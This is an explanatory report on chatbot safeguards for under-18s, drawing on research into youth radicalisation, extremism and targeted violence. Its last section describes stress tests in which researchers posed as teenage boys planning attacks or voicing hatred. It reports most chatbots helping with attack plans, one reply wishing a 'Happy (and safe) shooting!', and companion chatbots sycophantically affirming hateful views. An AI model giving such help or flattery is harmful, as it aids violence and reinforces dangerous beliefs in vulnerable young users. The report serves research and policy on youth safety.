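# Safeguards for minors using chatbots, in light of research on youth radicalisation

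## What are radicalisation, violent extremism and chatbot safeguards?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most teenagers in the United States have used one, and companies that run chatbots apply extra safeguards to users under 18, partly to address the danger of violence. A teenager who is drifting towards an extremist movement, or planning an attack on a school, may talk to a chatbot about it, and the replies may help or do harm. Researchers and police agencies had studied young people's paths to violence for some two decades before chatbots became common. Much of what anyone can say about the safeguards therefore relies on applying older findings to chatbots, and many of those findings concern social media, online groups or adult offenders.

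### Radicalisation, extremism and other violence

Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs (cognitive radicalisation) or to support or commit violence for them (behavioural radicalisation). The word entered counter-terrorism policy at the start of this century, and scholars still argue over it. *Non‐criminal justice interventions for countering cognitive and behavioural radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a review of programmes for young people, notes that the term has no single definition. It also classes support for violent acts or groups as cognitive radicalisation, and reserves "behavioural" for committing such an act or joining such a group.

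This distinction matters for chatbots because a chat log contains only words. On the stricter reading, a teenager who praises a mass murderer to a chatbot has shown cognitive radicalisation at most, and the log alone will rarely be enough to tell whether they will act. There is also no single typical route to look for, because personal, family, social and wider circumstances combine differently in each case.

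Violent extremism means supporting or using violence to advance an ideological cause. It is broader than terrorism, which EU law defines as certain serious crimes that aim to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilise a country's basic structures. Violent extremism has no legal definition at EU level, according to the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Europol, the EU's police agency.

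Two further terms cover violence that may have no ideological cause. Targeted violence is an attack on a person, group or place chosen beforehand, such as a school shooting. The motive may be ideological, or it may be a grudge, despair or a wish for fame. Nihilistic violence is violence for its own sake, for notoriety or for status in an online group, with little or no political aim. In the Associated Press' *A third of EU terror suspects arrested last year were under 18* (2026), the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, Bartjan Wegter, described it as "violence for the sake of violence". The article also covers a 16-year-old boy in Finland who stabbed three female students in 2025. He had allegedly shared a manifesto in which he wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and he recorded the attack on Snapchat.

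Much of this violence has links to what police call the Com, a loose collection of online groups. Europol describes some that groom and blackmail victims, mostly underage girls, into harming themselves on camera, and others that concentrate on arson, stabbings or murder. Members often want recognition from one another above all. Young people are therefore both victims and perpetrators, and a safeguard that treats every under-18 only as a possible attacker would miss many who are in danger.

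One young person can fit several of these labels at once. *Young people and violent extremism*, by the Five Eyes security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), describes a 14-year-old Australian boy who held a racist ideology and admired a terrorist. Police received a report that he planned to shoot students at his high school. His case involves both violent extremism and targeted violence. Police charged a teenager in Darwin in November 2026 with collecting or making documents likely to facilitate terrorist acts. According to Xinhua's *2nd teenager from Australia's NT charged in counterterrorism investigation* (2026), investigators found material glorifying mass-casualty attacks at schools, which need not involve any political cause.

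Other young people fit none of the labels well. A teenager may be fascinated by attackers without supporting a cause or planning an attack, yet long stretches of his chats could look much like those of someone who does both.

The labels have also become harder to apply. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from counter-terrorism and intelligence services in 23 EU countries and found that the boundaries between ideologies are increasingly blurred. Europol's analysts add that radicalised young people often have only a superficial grasp of the ideology they profess, which leaves them open to a shifting mix of ideas. Governments classify similar acts differently. Canada put 764, a notorious group within the Com, on its list of terrorist organisations in December 2025. Some EU countries have classed incidents linked to the Com as terrorism, while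 other violent acts from the same circles have been recorded as ordinary crime.

A chatbot safeguard that looks for the names, slogans and symbols of known extremist groups would detect little in a case like the Finnish one. VOX-Pol's *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* (2026) compares jihadists, the violent extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks, and concludes that AI safety tests need to examine how each of them uses particular tools, because a single general test will miss the differences.

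### Chatbots and feeds

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is designed to help with many kinds of request, such as a maths problem, an essay or a question about a rash. A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or character. On Character.ai, for example, users talk to invented personalities. People don't always use chatbots according to these categories, and many teenagers confide in the same general-purpose chatbot they use for homework.

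Both kinds usually run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. Developers then refine the model, partly by training it on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to like agreement, so these ratings are one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A sycophantic chatbot may give a weak essay too much praise. If a boy writes that his classmates deserve to suffer, the worry is that the chatbot will express sympathy for his grievance and then keep agreeing when he says what he would like to do about it.

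Most research on online radicalisation concerns social media feeds rather than chatbots. A feed is a stream of other people's posts, which software ranks by how likely each is to hold the user's attention. Millar (2026) explains how this ranking can push people towards more extreme material, because posts that provoke outrage or grievance hold attention well. Europol's analysts write that algorithms increase the reach of terrorist content and that young people are particularly susceptible to it.

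A chatbot writes a reply to what the user has just typed, usually in light of the earlier conversation, rather than ranking existing posts, so the user largely decides where the conversation goes. Nobody else is present to object, report what they have seen or encourage the user. Because the text is new each time, a company cannot simply compare it with a library of known propaganda, as platforms do with videos and images. The company can in principle read the whole exchange, whereas police and platforms often cannot read the encrypted messaging groups to which, according to Europol, people commonly move once their interest in extremism has deepened.

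Vision of Humanity's *Youth Terror Warning* (2026), an article from the think tank that compiles the Global Terrorism Index, describes a boy who was 14 when he planned a terrorist attack in Sydney. The court heard that he first met extremist material on TikTok, which showed him more and more violent content, and that he then went to the encrypted app Telegram for validation from other people. This took about five and a half weeks. A sycophantic chatbot could provide similar validation at any hour, without a recruiter. Nothing in the article suggests that one did so here, and the comparison is an inference from how the two technologies work.

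### How many teenagers use chatbots

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between late September and early October 2025. In the survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten used them every day. They mainly used them for schoolwork and looking things up. Fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, which matters for safeguards that depend on parents.

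*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published by the Youth AI Safety Institute in October, reports higher figures from a newer survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots require users to be 13 or older, yet nearly half of the 9-to-12-year-olds had used one, including 36% of the nine-year-olds. Pew asked different questions, so the gap between its 64% and this survey's 77% does not reliably measure growth.

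The highest numbers come from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). It found that 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds had used one both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Pew's figure was only 12%, and the difference in wording probably explains much of the gap. A boy whom NPR interviewed had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test, which counts as turning to a chatbot under stress but hardly amounts to seeking a confidant. Students who used AI when in distress also reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. The charity's head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned that the data cannot show whether chatbots contributed to these problems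 or whether unhappy students are more likely to use them.

All of these figures are American, and they measure use rather than how many young people ever bring up violence with a chatbot.

### Why security agencies treat minors separately

In December 2024, the Five Eyes agencies published their first joint public research paper, which was about youth radicalisation. The head of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, said the choice of subject showed how pressing the problem had become. The paper defines minors as people under 18 and young people as those under 25.

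The agencies argue that a radicalised minor can pose as credible a threat as an adult, but minors are harder to deal with. It is difficult to judge the intent of someone who spends a lot of time online, especially in groups where joking about terrorist attacks is normal. Adolescent development complicates any contact with the police, and a terrorism case can affect a young person for life even if no attack takes place. The agencies also think they usually hear of a child too late, so they want families, schools and mental health services to act earlier.

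One of their New Zealand cases shows the problem with intent. The intelligence service there learned of an account posting violent rhetoric in white supremacist groups, along with statements about wanting to die. The user was a minor. Police worked with his family, who restricted his time online and enrolled him in a youth group, and the service closed its investigation because it judged that he had little intent or ability to attack anyone. The agencies chose these cases themselves, so the cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

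Australia's national counts are among the most detailed. The Australian Federal Police's *Five-Eyes security and law enforcement agencies release joint authored analysis* reported that the force's joint counter-terrorism teams had investigated 35 people aged 17 or under since January 2020. The youngest was 12, and police had charged 57% of them with an offence. Two years later, Xinhua's *Australian authorities open dedicated hub to track online youth radicalization* (2026) quoted a police commander who put the number of minors facing terrorism charges at 37 over four years. Vision of Humanity reports the same 37 but dates the period from 2020, and adds that minors now account for 40% of the teams' active cases. The earlier figure covered charges for any offence and the later one only terrorism charges, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend. But by the commander's count, 32 of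 the 37 came in the last two years.

Police in the European Union arrested 486 people for terrorism-related offences in 2025. Europol counted 130 aged 18 or younger, about 28% of the 463 whose ages were known. The Associated Press put the share of under-18s at around a third, which is more than Europol's count supports because the 130 includes 18-year-olds. Euronews (2026) gives 133 of 449 for 2024, but that group includes young adults as well as minors, so it is a poor baseline. Vision of Humanity reports a much larger share, 42% of terrorism-related investigations across Europe and North America in 2025. That figure covers investigations rather than arrests, and teenagers may be easier to investigate than to charge.

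All of these figures reflect police attention rather than how common extremism is among teenagers. Europol's totals depend on what each country's law treats as terrorism, and its analysts acknowledge that rising arrests may partly reflect more effective policing. The Australian numbers are so small that a few cases can shift the percentages. They may also rise because in November 2026 Australia opened an A$74 million centre where police and intelligence officers will look for online extremism together. More officers searching will probably find more cases, whether or not extremism has increased.

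### Three safeguards and three levels of prevention

Chatbot companies can use three main safeguards. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band, such as asking for a date of birth, checking documents, estimating age from a face or inferring it from behaviour. Companies can also change how the chatbot behaves with young users, for example by limiting violent role-play or encouraging them to talk to a trusted adult when a conversation is about hatred. Referral means passing a concern about a person to someone outside the conversation, such as a parent, a school, a prevention programme or the police.

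Practitioners group efforts to prevent extremism by whom they reach. Primary prevention aims to build resilience among young people in general, most of whom will never be at risk. Secondary prevention is work with people judged at risk of radicalisation, and includes the UK's Prevent programme, which receives many referrals of children. Tertiary prevention is work with people already radicalised, often after a conviction.

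Age assurance and changes to the chatbot's behaviour are closest to primary prevention, because they apply to every young user, or at least every user the company believes is young. Referral singles out one person and may bring them into a secondary programme. Lewis and colleagues list family members, friends and front-line staff among the people who usually make such referrals, and most of them know the young person. A chatbot company has only the conversation, and perhaps an account name and an estimate of the user's age.

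## How do adolescents move towards violence, and what does going online add?

Researchers have mostly studied young people's paths to extremist violence through surveys. They question large groups about their lives and opinions to see which circumstances go with support for violence. Several teams have pooled the results of such surveys in meta-analyses, which give one overall estimate for each circumstance. Emmelkamp, Asscher and colleagues (2020), in *Risk factors for (violent) radicalization in juveniles*, pooled 30 studies with 247 separate results and sorted the possible risk factors into 17 groups. Fifteen had a statistically reliable link with radicalisation, and the correlations ranged from 0.080 to 0.482.

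### What the correlations mean

A correlation, usually written *r*, measures how closely two things go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise in perfect step, and a negative value means one falls as the other rises. Squaring it gives the shared variance, which is roughly how much of the difference between people on one measure goes along with differences on the other. A correlation of 0.1 means 1% shared variance, 0.3 means 9% and 0.48 means 23%. Even the strongest factor in the analysis therefore leaves about three-quarters of the variation among young people unexplained.

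Suppose a survey measures a risk factor and support for violence, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, 50 out of 100 teenagers who score above average on the risk factor would also score above average on support for violence. With a correlation of 0.1, the number would be about 53, rising to about 60 at 0.3 and about 66 at 0.48.

Scoring above average on a questionnaire is also very different from attacking someone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers will one day commit an attack, and that 20% of teenagers in general but 60% of the future attackers have a strong sense of grievance. Six of the attackers have the grievance, and so do about 20,000 teenagers who will never hurt anyone. Aggrieved teenagers are six times as likely as the others to attack, yet only about one in 3,300 of them does. The correlation is just 0.01 because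 attacks are so rare. A risk factor can therefore have a tiny correlation with violence and still reflect a real difference in risk, but it would not identify the attackers. Signs of a particular plan, such as telling a friend about it, may identify them better than general risk factors do.

Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, start from the same puzzle of why most people in similar circumstances do not radicalise, and why most of those who do never turn to violence. Researchers usually answer that risk factors add up and interact. Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Protective Factors Associated with Violent Extremism*, a synthesis of earlier reviews on adults, stress that no single factor leads to violent extremism. They cite a comparison in which violent radicals had more risk factors and fewer protective ones than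 non-violent radicals. The pooled correlations describe one factor at a time, so they cannot show which combinations matter.

### Beliefs, schools and families

The three strongest factors for juveniles were activism, believing that one's own group is superior and feeling distant from other people. Delinquency and aggression, bad company, lower education and a sense of discrimination all had small correlations, and poverty had the weakest. I would treat this ranking with some caution.

 

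Believing that one's own people are superior is already part of an extremist outlook, so its correlation with extremism partly measures the same thing twice. Activism is also a poor warning sign, because most of it is lawful, and a company that treated teenagers' political enthusiasm as a danger would mainly flag campaigners.

Among young people, personality and a sense that one's group is under threat were more strongly linked to extremist behaviour and willingness to act than to extremist attitudes. Negative parenting and disconnection from society were more strongly linked to religious than to right-wing radicalisation, which is a reason to doubt that one profile could fit every young extremist.

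*Protective factors against extremism and violent radicalization in youth* (Duindam, van Loon and Lösel, 2025) pooled 41 studies covering 55,563 people and found a protective link for six of 12 groups of factors. The strongest was school achievement (−0.21, or about 4% of the variance), followed by being female (−0.16), prosocial behaviour (−0.14), involved parents (−0.13), fair treatment by the authorities (−0.11) and good contact with other social groups (−0.10). These links are modest, and the link with school achievement was weaker for left-wing radicalisation than for right-wing or religious forms.

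The main source on family factors is a Campbell Collaboration systematic review, *Is radicalization a family issue?* (Zych and Nasaescu, 2022), which covered 33 studies of 148,081 adults and adolescents. The strongest factors were parents who passed on bias and mistrust towards other cultures (effect size 0.27) and having extremist relatives (0.26). Family conflict had a much weaker link (0.11). High family income and status (−0.03), a larger family (−0.05) and strong family commitment (−0.06) had the weakest links, and were associated with slightly less radicalisation. Zych and Nasaescu rated the risk of bias in most of the studies as high, and found no eligible studies testing whether family programmes reduce radicalisation.

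Much of this resembles what criminologists know about ordinary youth crime. A NSW Government (2023) review of people aged 18 and under drew on research into violent offending, substance abuse and mental health, partly because the risk factors overlap. But radicalised minors may not look like typical young offenders. Henrich, Ireland and Lewis (2025), in *Radicalisation across the community and forensic units*, cite a study in which radicalised minors were less likely to have previous convictions than teenagers convicted of non-extremist offences, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a teenager is not being radicalised. This is compatible with the link between delinquency and radicalisation among juveniles, since radicalised teenagers could be more likely to have a record than their classmates but less likely than other young offenders.

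### Grievance, isolation and belonging

People often explain radicalisation by grievance, and the pooled data give this some support. Wolfowicz's *Does context matter?* reports correlations from studies of people of all ages in democratic countries. Support for radical violence had a correlation of 0.15 with political grievance, 0.20 with poor integration into society, 0.04 with anxiety and 0.00 with depression. Henrich and colleagues found conflicting results on mental health across the 31 studies that dealt with it.

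The larger correlations concern how people respond to a grievance. Moral neutralisation, or finding reasons why a wrong act is acceptable, correlated with support for violence at 0.32. The intention to take part in violence correlated with anger at 0.40 and with already supporting violence at 0.48. Strong identification with one's own group barely correlated with support for violence (0.07) but correlated noticeably with the intention to commit it (0.25). Group identification may therefore matter more for the step from opinion to action than for the opinion, although the two figures come from different studies.

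Research on adolescents suggests why belonging might matter especially at that age. According to *Evidence of Psychological Manipulation in the Process of Violent Radicalization*, a study of the cell behind the 2017 attacks in Catalonia, young people are more sensitive to grievances, peer influence and, above all, peer rejection. *Far Right Violent Radicalization Profiles of Youth in the Netherlands* identifies a taste for provocation as well as a search for identity and recognition. A teenager who posts a swastika to shock his classmates may have no other interest in it, or he may be starting to look for people who admire it.

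Contact through a screen may not relieve isolation. *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* describes an experiment in which researchers isolated healthy 16-to-19-year-olds, some of whom could still interact with others virtually. Participants with and without virtual contact both reported more loneliness and reacted more strongly to threats. The experiment did not study violence and was far shorter than the loneliness some adolescents live with, so it shows only that online contact did not fully replace in-person contact.

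### Watching, searching and meeting people

*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) is a Campbell review of 53 studies, 49 observational and four experimental. The review separated attitudes, which included intentions, from involvement in violence. Only two kinds of media use had enough studies of violence to pool.

| Type of media use | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with radical violence |
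|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | not pooled |
| Time spent online | 0.05 | not pooled |
| Posting political views | 0.09 | not pooled |
| Taking part in discussion forums | 0.17 | not pooled |
| Attachment to an online network | 0.20 | not pooled |
| Actively seeking or engaging with radical content | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Passive exposure to radical content | 0.24 | 0.23 |

What people see online matters more in these data than how long they spend there, which matters very little. Passive exposure to radical content had a correlation of 0.28 with attitudes, compared with 0.10 for merely violent content. Radical content is material that could increase support for terrorism, such as Islamic State propaganda.

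Seeking out radical material was linked to radical attitudes about as strongly as coming across it. The link with violence was slightly stronger for seeking, but the margins of error overlap widely. The clearest difference was between kinds of searching. Looking for information about radical groups had a correlation of 0.31 with radical attitudes, compared with 0.19 for seeking radical videos and 0.16 for seeking beheading videos. An interest in gore therefore seems to have been a weaker sign than an interest in the groups, though these three figures come from two studies by the same team.

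Evidence on online contact is thinner. The figure for forums comes from two studies with 429 participants, and the figure for attachment to an online network falls from 0.20 to 0.07 without one of its studies. Da Silva and colleagues, however, list online contact with radicals among the factors for actual violence in adults. In a German survey of 6,715 pupils with an average age of 14.7, which Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd include, using the internet to find friends correlated at 0.14 with right-wing radical attitudes and 0.05 with Islamist ones.

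*Play as a Nazi prison guard* (2026) reports interviews with 18 researchers, practitioners and policymakers, who saw online gaming as a prominent concern because children can meet extremist content and recruiters there too. Interviews with experts cannot show how many children do so or what happens to them afterwards.

The quantitative research has a serious gap on online subcultures of violence. The media review counted only violence in the name of a cause, so it left out nihilistic violence such as that linked to the Com. It does mention forums for "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners. These forums have thousands of members, and prominent attackers have often been very active on them. But most members never attack anyone, so even heavy posting there is a weak predictor of who will.

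### Cause, catalyst or host

Researchers disagree about what these correlations mean. The argument that the internet is a cause starts from social learning theory, which holds that people pick up attitudes from those around them, especially when contact is frequent and they see others rewarded for the attitude. An online group can supply both at any hour. Repeated messages that dehumanise other people may also make violence against them seem legitimate.

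The opposing view is that people choose media that match the beliefs they already hold. Adolescents with low self-control may take more risks, spend more time online and come across more radical material, so their exposure could be a by-product of the trait that makes them dangerous. In research on media and aggression, some studies found that effects shrank by as much as half once they controlled for such traits. Both processes can operate at once, as when a hostile boy looks for hostile material, becomes more hostile because of it, and looks for more.

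Experiments could separate the two, but researchers can hardly immerse teenagers in propaganda. The four experiments that Wolfowicz and colleagues found mostly showed people news stories, political messages or film clips. Only one used an Islamic State video, which was about six minutes long. Across 3,196 participants, exposure raised radical attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, and the margin of error included zero. When the team left out studies that reported only regression results, the estimate rose to 0.19. A single viewing therefore seems to have little effect, but we can infer hardly anything from this about a 14-year-old who spends hours a day for months among people who approve of violence.

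Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024), in *Understanding the Role of the Internet in the Process of Radicalisation*, coded professional assessments of 235 convicted extremists in England and Wales and concluded that the internet was playing an increasingly prominent role in radicalisation. Their follow-up, summarised on the website of GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, covered 490 people, nearly everyone convicted of extremist offences there between October 2010 and December 2021. Bournemouth University (2022) announced the results under a headline that terrorists were more likely to be radicalised online but internet plots were more likely to fail.

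These records show how offenders' lives changed, but they include nobody who saw the same material and did not offend. Almost everyone began doing more online over those years, so extremists would have too. Online activity also leaves evidence that police can find, which may bring some people to court who would once have escaped notice.

Binder and Kenyon (2022), in *Terrorism and the internet*, describe a general consensus that the internet facilitates or catalyses radicalisation far more than it drives it. That seems the most reasonable reading, though the evidence that the internet speeds up radicalisation is weaker than "consensus" suggests. The Sydney boy who went from TikTok to Telegram moved fast, but nobody can know how he would have developed without a phone. Asking what going online adds may also be partly misconceived for today's teenagers. The review *Public Mental Health Approaches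 to Online Radicalisation* describes online and offline life as happening at the same time, as when a boy receives a video from a school friend.

### Few children and fewer acts

All of these findings have limits that matter for safeguards aimed at under-18s. Researchers can ask thousands of pupils whether violence is justified, but few of those pupils will ever commit any. The review from which Wolfowicz took his figures could examine 100 factors for radical attitudes, 45 for intentions and only 33 for behaviour. In the media review, every study of violent behaviour that reported participants' average age had an average of at least 20.

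Most studies are also cross-sectional. They question people only once, so they cannot show whether the radical content or the radical views came first. Only two studies in the media review followed people over time. Longer projects do not settle the matter by themselves. *Shattered Safety?* (2026) used data on young people in Zurich from age 13 to 24 to study distress in adolescence and violent extremist attitudes in early adulthood. The researchers modelled the attitudes only as an outcome, and acknowledge that distress and extremist attitudes probably influence each other.

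Children under 16 are the group researchers know least about. Of the 96 studies that Henrich and colleagues reviewed, 14 used students or adolescents. In the media review, only the German survey reported an average age below 17. Even the juvenile samples that Emmelkamp's team pooled included some young adults. In April 2025, Petrosino and Morgan published *Prevalence and Risk and Protective Factors for Radicalization Among School‐Aged Youth*, a plan for a Campbell review to fill this gap, and wrote that no earlier review had isolated ages 5 to 17. The finished review does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. It may not tell us much about violence, because they expected to find mostly studies of attitudes.

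### Which features of chatbots matter

The media review's searches stopped in August 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so what follows about chatbots is inference.

Time spent with a chatbot is unlikely to be a useful sign of radicalisation, since time online in general has so little to do with it. There may be good reasons to limit a teenager's hours with a companion chatbot, but not on the basis of these studies. The subject of the conversation is a more promising sign, particularly because asking for information about radical groups had the highest correlation with radicalisation of any kind of searching, and people use chatbots to ask for information. Even so, that correlation of 0.31 explains only about 10% of the variance, and a pupil writing an essay on Islamic State will ask many of the same questions.

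The chatbot's own replies may matter more. Feeling badly treated is common and only weakly related to support for violence, while excusing violence is much more strongly related to it. These correlations suggest watching for the point where complaint turns into justification. A reply that takes a teenager's humiliation seriously is probably harmless or helpful. One that agrees his classmates deserve to be hurt could reinforce the belief associated with intending to act, so sycophancy is a more plausible danger here than sympathy.

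A chatbot cannot introduce a user to a violent group as a forum can, unless it directs him to one. A companion chatbot that plays an admired attacker or a recruiter comes closer to providing such contact. It is unclear whether an artificial friend would keep a lonely teenager away from such groups or leave him lonelier, and the isolation experiment gives only slight reason to expect that it would leave him lonelier.

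Depression was not correlated with support for violence, so distress by itself should not count as a sign of extremism. A teenager who tells a chatbot he is miserable still needs help with his distress.

Adolescents with involved parents tend to be less radicalised, which supports telling parents when something is wrong. But among the German pupils, parents' knowledge of what their children did online had a correlation of only −0.07 with right-wing attitudes and 0.03 with Islamist attitudes. Having extremist relatives is also among the family factors most strongly linked to radicalisation, so an automatic message home would sometimes reach the person who taught the child extremist views.

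## How do chatbots respond to young people who voice hatred or plan violence?

On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had been confiding in an artificial "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion chatbot. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) discuss the case in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that researches extremism. They write that Chail came to see the chatbot as a sentient, angelic being who was guiding his destiny, and killing the Queen as a moral act. By their account, the chatbot never openly advocated terrorism, but it kept affirming what he wrote, and nobody else was in the conversation to object.

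Chail's case has been treated as a model of how a chatbot can help to radicalise someone: over many chats with Replika, a private fantasy grew into a justification for murder. But the order of events does not show what caused what, and nobody can know what he would have come to believe without the chatbot. Chail took the program for an angel, so he may already have been seriously unwell, and its approval may have hardened his plan or only accompanied it. He was also an adult, so a safeguard for under-18s would not have covered him.

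The Finnish boy who recorded his attack on Snapchat had used a chatbot in a more practical way. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he spent months using one to refine his manifesto and plan before the stabbings at his school in Pirkkala. The word "refine" suggests that he already had something to work on, but not how much the chatbot contributed. Nobody can know whether he would have written a clumsier manifesto and attacked anyway without the chatbot, or whether he would have lost interest if its replies had challenged him.

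Cases of a chatbot shaping someone's beliefs seem to be much rarer than cases of an attacker using one as a tool. GNET has called Chail the only confirmed example of a chatbot aiding self-radicalisation towards political violence, though it noted that a French court case against a radicalised youth suggested something similar. By July, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British non-profit organisation, had counted over 30 publicly known cases of people getting practical help from AI with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, and linked them to more than 70 deaths. A count like this will grow as more people use chatbots, even if chatbots make nobody more violent, because police now find chat logs where they once found search histories. Nobody compiles the logs of teenagers who asked similar questions and hurt no one.

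Chail's chatbot approved of a belief, and the Finnish boy's helped with a plan. Researchers have tested chatbots for both failures, using invented users.

### Invented boys planning attacks

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, published *Killer Apps*, a test it had run with CNN. Its researchers opened accounts as two 13-year-old boys and tried ten chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, these were seven general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, plus Snapchat's My AI and two companion apps, Character.ai and Replika. Some of the accounts were in the United States and others in Ireland, according to *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), Better Internet for Kids' notes of a talk by the organisation.

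The researchers wrote 18 scenarios, which Gizmodo describes as involving school shooters, political assassins, knife attackers and bombers. In each, the supposed boy sent two messages that should have caused alarm, then made two requests for practical information. The researchers ran every conversation twice with each of the ten chatbots and scored the answers to the requests, 72 per chatbot and 720 in total.

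In a study of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), about 75% of answers helped a boy with his plan for violence, and 12% discouraged him. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* reports that CCDH counted an answer as discouraging if it recognised the violent intent and warned of the safety, moral or legal consequences. CCDH's slides on the website of Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety network, show that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. One DeepSeek reply, quoted on CCDH's website, wished the would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

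Claude was the exception, refusing in 68% of its answers and discouraging the boy in 76%. Each chatbot gave 72 answers, so Claude gave about 55 of the roughly 86 discouraging replies in the whole test, and the other nine chatbots together discouraged him only about 5% of the time. Claude sometimes discouraged the boy without refusing, and it did not refuse in nearly a third of its answers.

Snapchat's My AI also refused in most cases, although it seldom discouraged the boy. Gizmodo calls it just a wrapper around ChatGPT, which was among the eight products that usually helped. If Gizmodo is right, two products built on the same company's technology behaved very differently, which suggests that much depends on the settings and filters a company adds.

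The test was small, as Gizmodo points out. Perplexity's 100% and Meta AI's 97% differ by only two answers, which is too few to rank the worst performers. Both scores are much too far from Claude's to be due to chance, at least for these 18 scenarios.

It is harder to judge how much the help would have mattered, because a boy who was refused could find a public building's layout or a shop's address in a minute with an ordinary search. The more serious failure is that most replies took no account of the alarming messages the user had already sent. A shop assistant who sold a knife to a boy who had just talked about hurting his classmates could not easily defend the sale by saying that he could have bought one elsewhere.

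Every account in the test belonged to a supposed 13-year-old, so the figures cannot show whether the chatbots were more careful with children than with adults. Every scenario also involved violence, so the test cannot show how the chatbots treat a pupil who asks an innocent question about a school shooting. A chatbot that refused to discuss weapons at all would have had a perfect record of not helping, but it could not have helped a pupil with a history essay that involved weapons.

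IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports the companies' replies. Meta said it had taken steps to address the problems since the test, and OpenAI and Google objected that they now had newer models with better safety features. Character.ai said its platform carries disclaimers explaining that all conversations are fictional. A disclaimer is a poor answer to this test, because real information about a real place is just as usable when it comes from a fictional character.

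OpenAI's objection is fair in that results for an old model may not apply to a newer one, but newer models are not always safer. CCDH had earlier asked two generations of ChatGPT the same questions about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. It found harmful content in 43% of GPT-4's replies and 53% of GPT-5's, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement. Those tests did not cover violence against others, but they show why a company's assurances about its next model need to be tested.

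### Conversations about hatred

Dukić and colleagues studied how ten chatbots respond to hateful opinions. Six were mainstream general-purpose chatbots, three were companions (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi), and one was Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social media platform popular with the far right. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study, which ISD published in July 2026.

Two analysts talked to each chatbot about antisemitism, misogyny and hostility to migrants. They did not pose as minors, but for each topic they played a user at three phases of radicalisation. In the first phase, which the team calls priming, he was curious or aggrieved but not yet an extremist. In the reinforcement phase he already held extremist views, and in the escalation phase he wanted to act on them. Each phase was a separate conversation of ten messages, for a total of 180 conversations and 1,800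 replies. Both analysts always opened with the same two messages, then worked from a loose script and improvised where a chatbot's reasoning looked weak.

Both analysts scored every reply from 1 to 5. A reply scored 1 if it rejected the harmful premise, 3 if it partly accepted the user's framing or missed a chance to interrupt him, and 5 if it endorsed or assisted harm. The analysts then met to settle their differences, and they averaged their scores in the fewer than a hundred cases where they could not agree.

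| Chatbot | Type | Average risk (1 to 5) | Replies scoring 4 or more, out of about 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
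| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Arya | Far-right platform | 4.2 | 162 |

Companions scored 2.0 on average and the mainstream general-purpose chatbots 1.5. About 6% of the companions' replies scored 4 or more, compared with about 2% for the general-purpose group. The team calls the difference statistically significant but urges caution because it is based on nine products. The two groups' results also overlap, with Character.ai doing better than Gemini and Meta AI. Nomi and Gemini together produced two-thirds of the high-risk replies from mainstream chatbots, so a rule that applied only to products sold as companions would miss a major source of those replies, Gemini.

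The set-up may also have widened the gap. The analysts had to give their companions a personality, and they asked for a friend who was, among other things, judgement-free, edgy and unafraid to speak the truth. A companion with those instructions will probably challenge its user less. But teenagers can ask for the same kind of friend, so the result may still be realistic for some of them.

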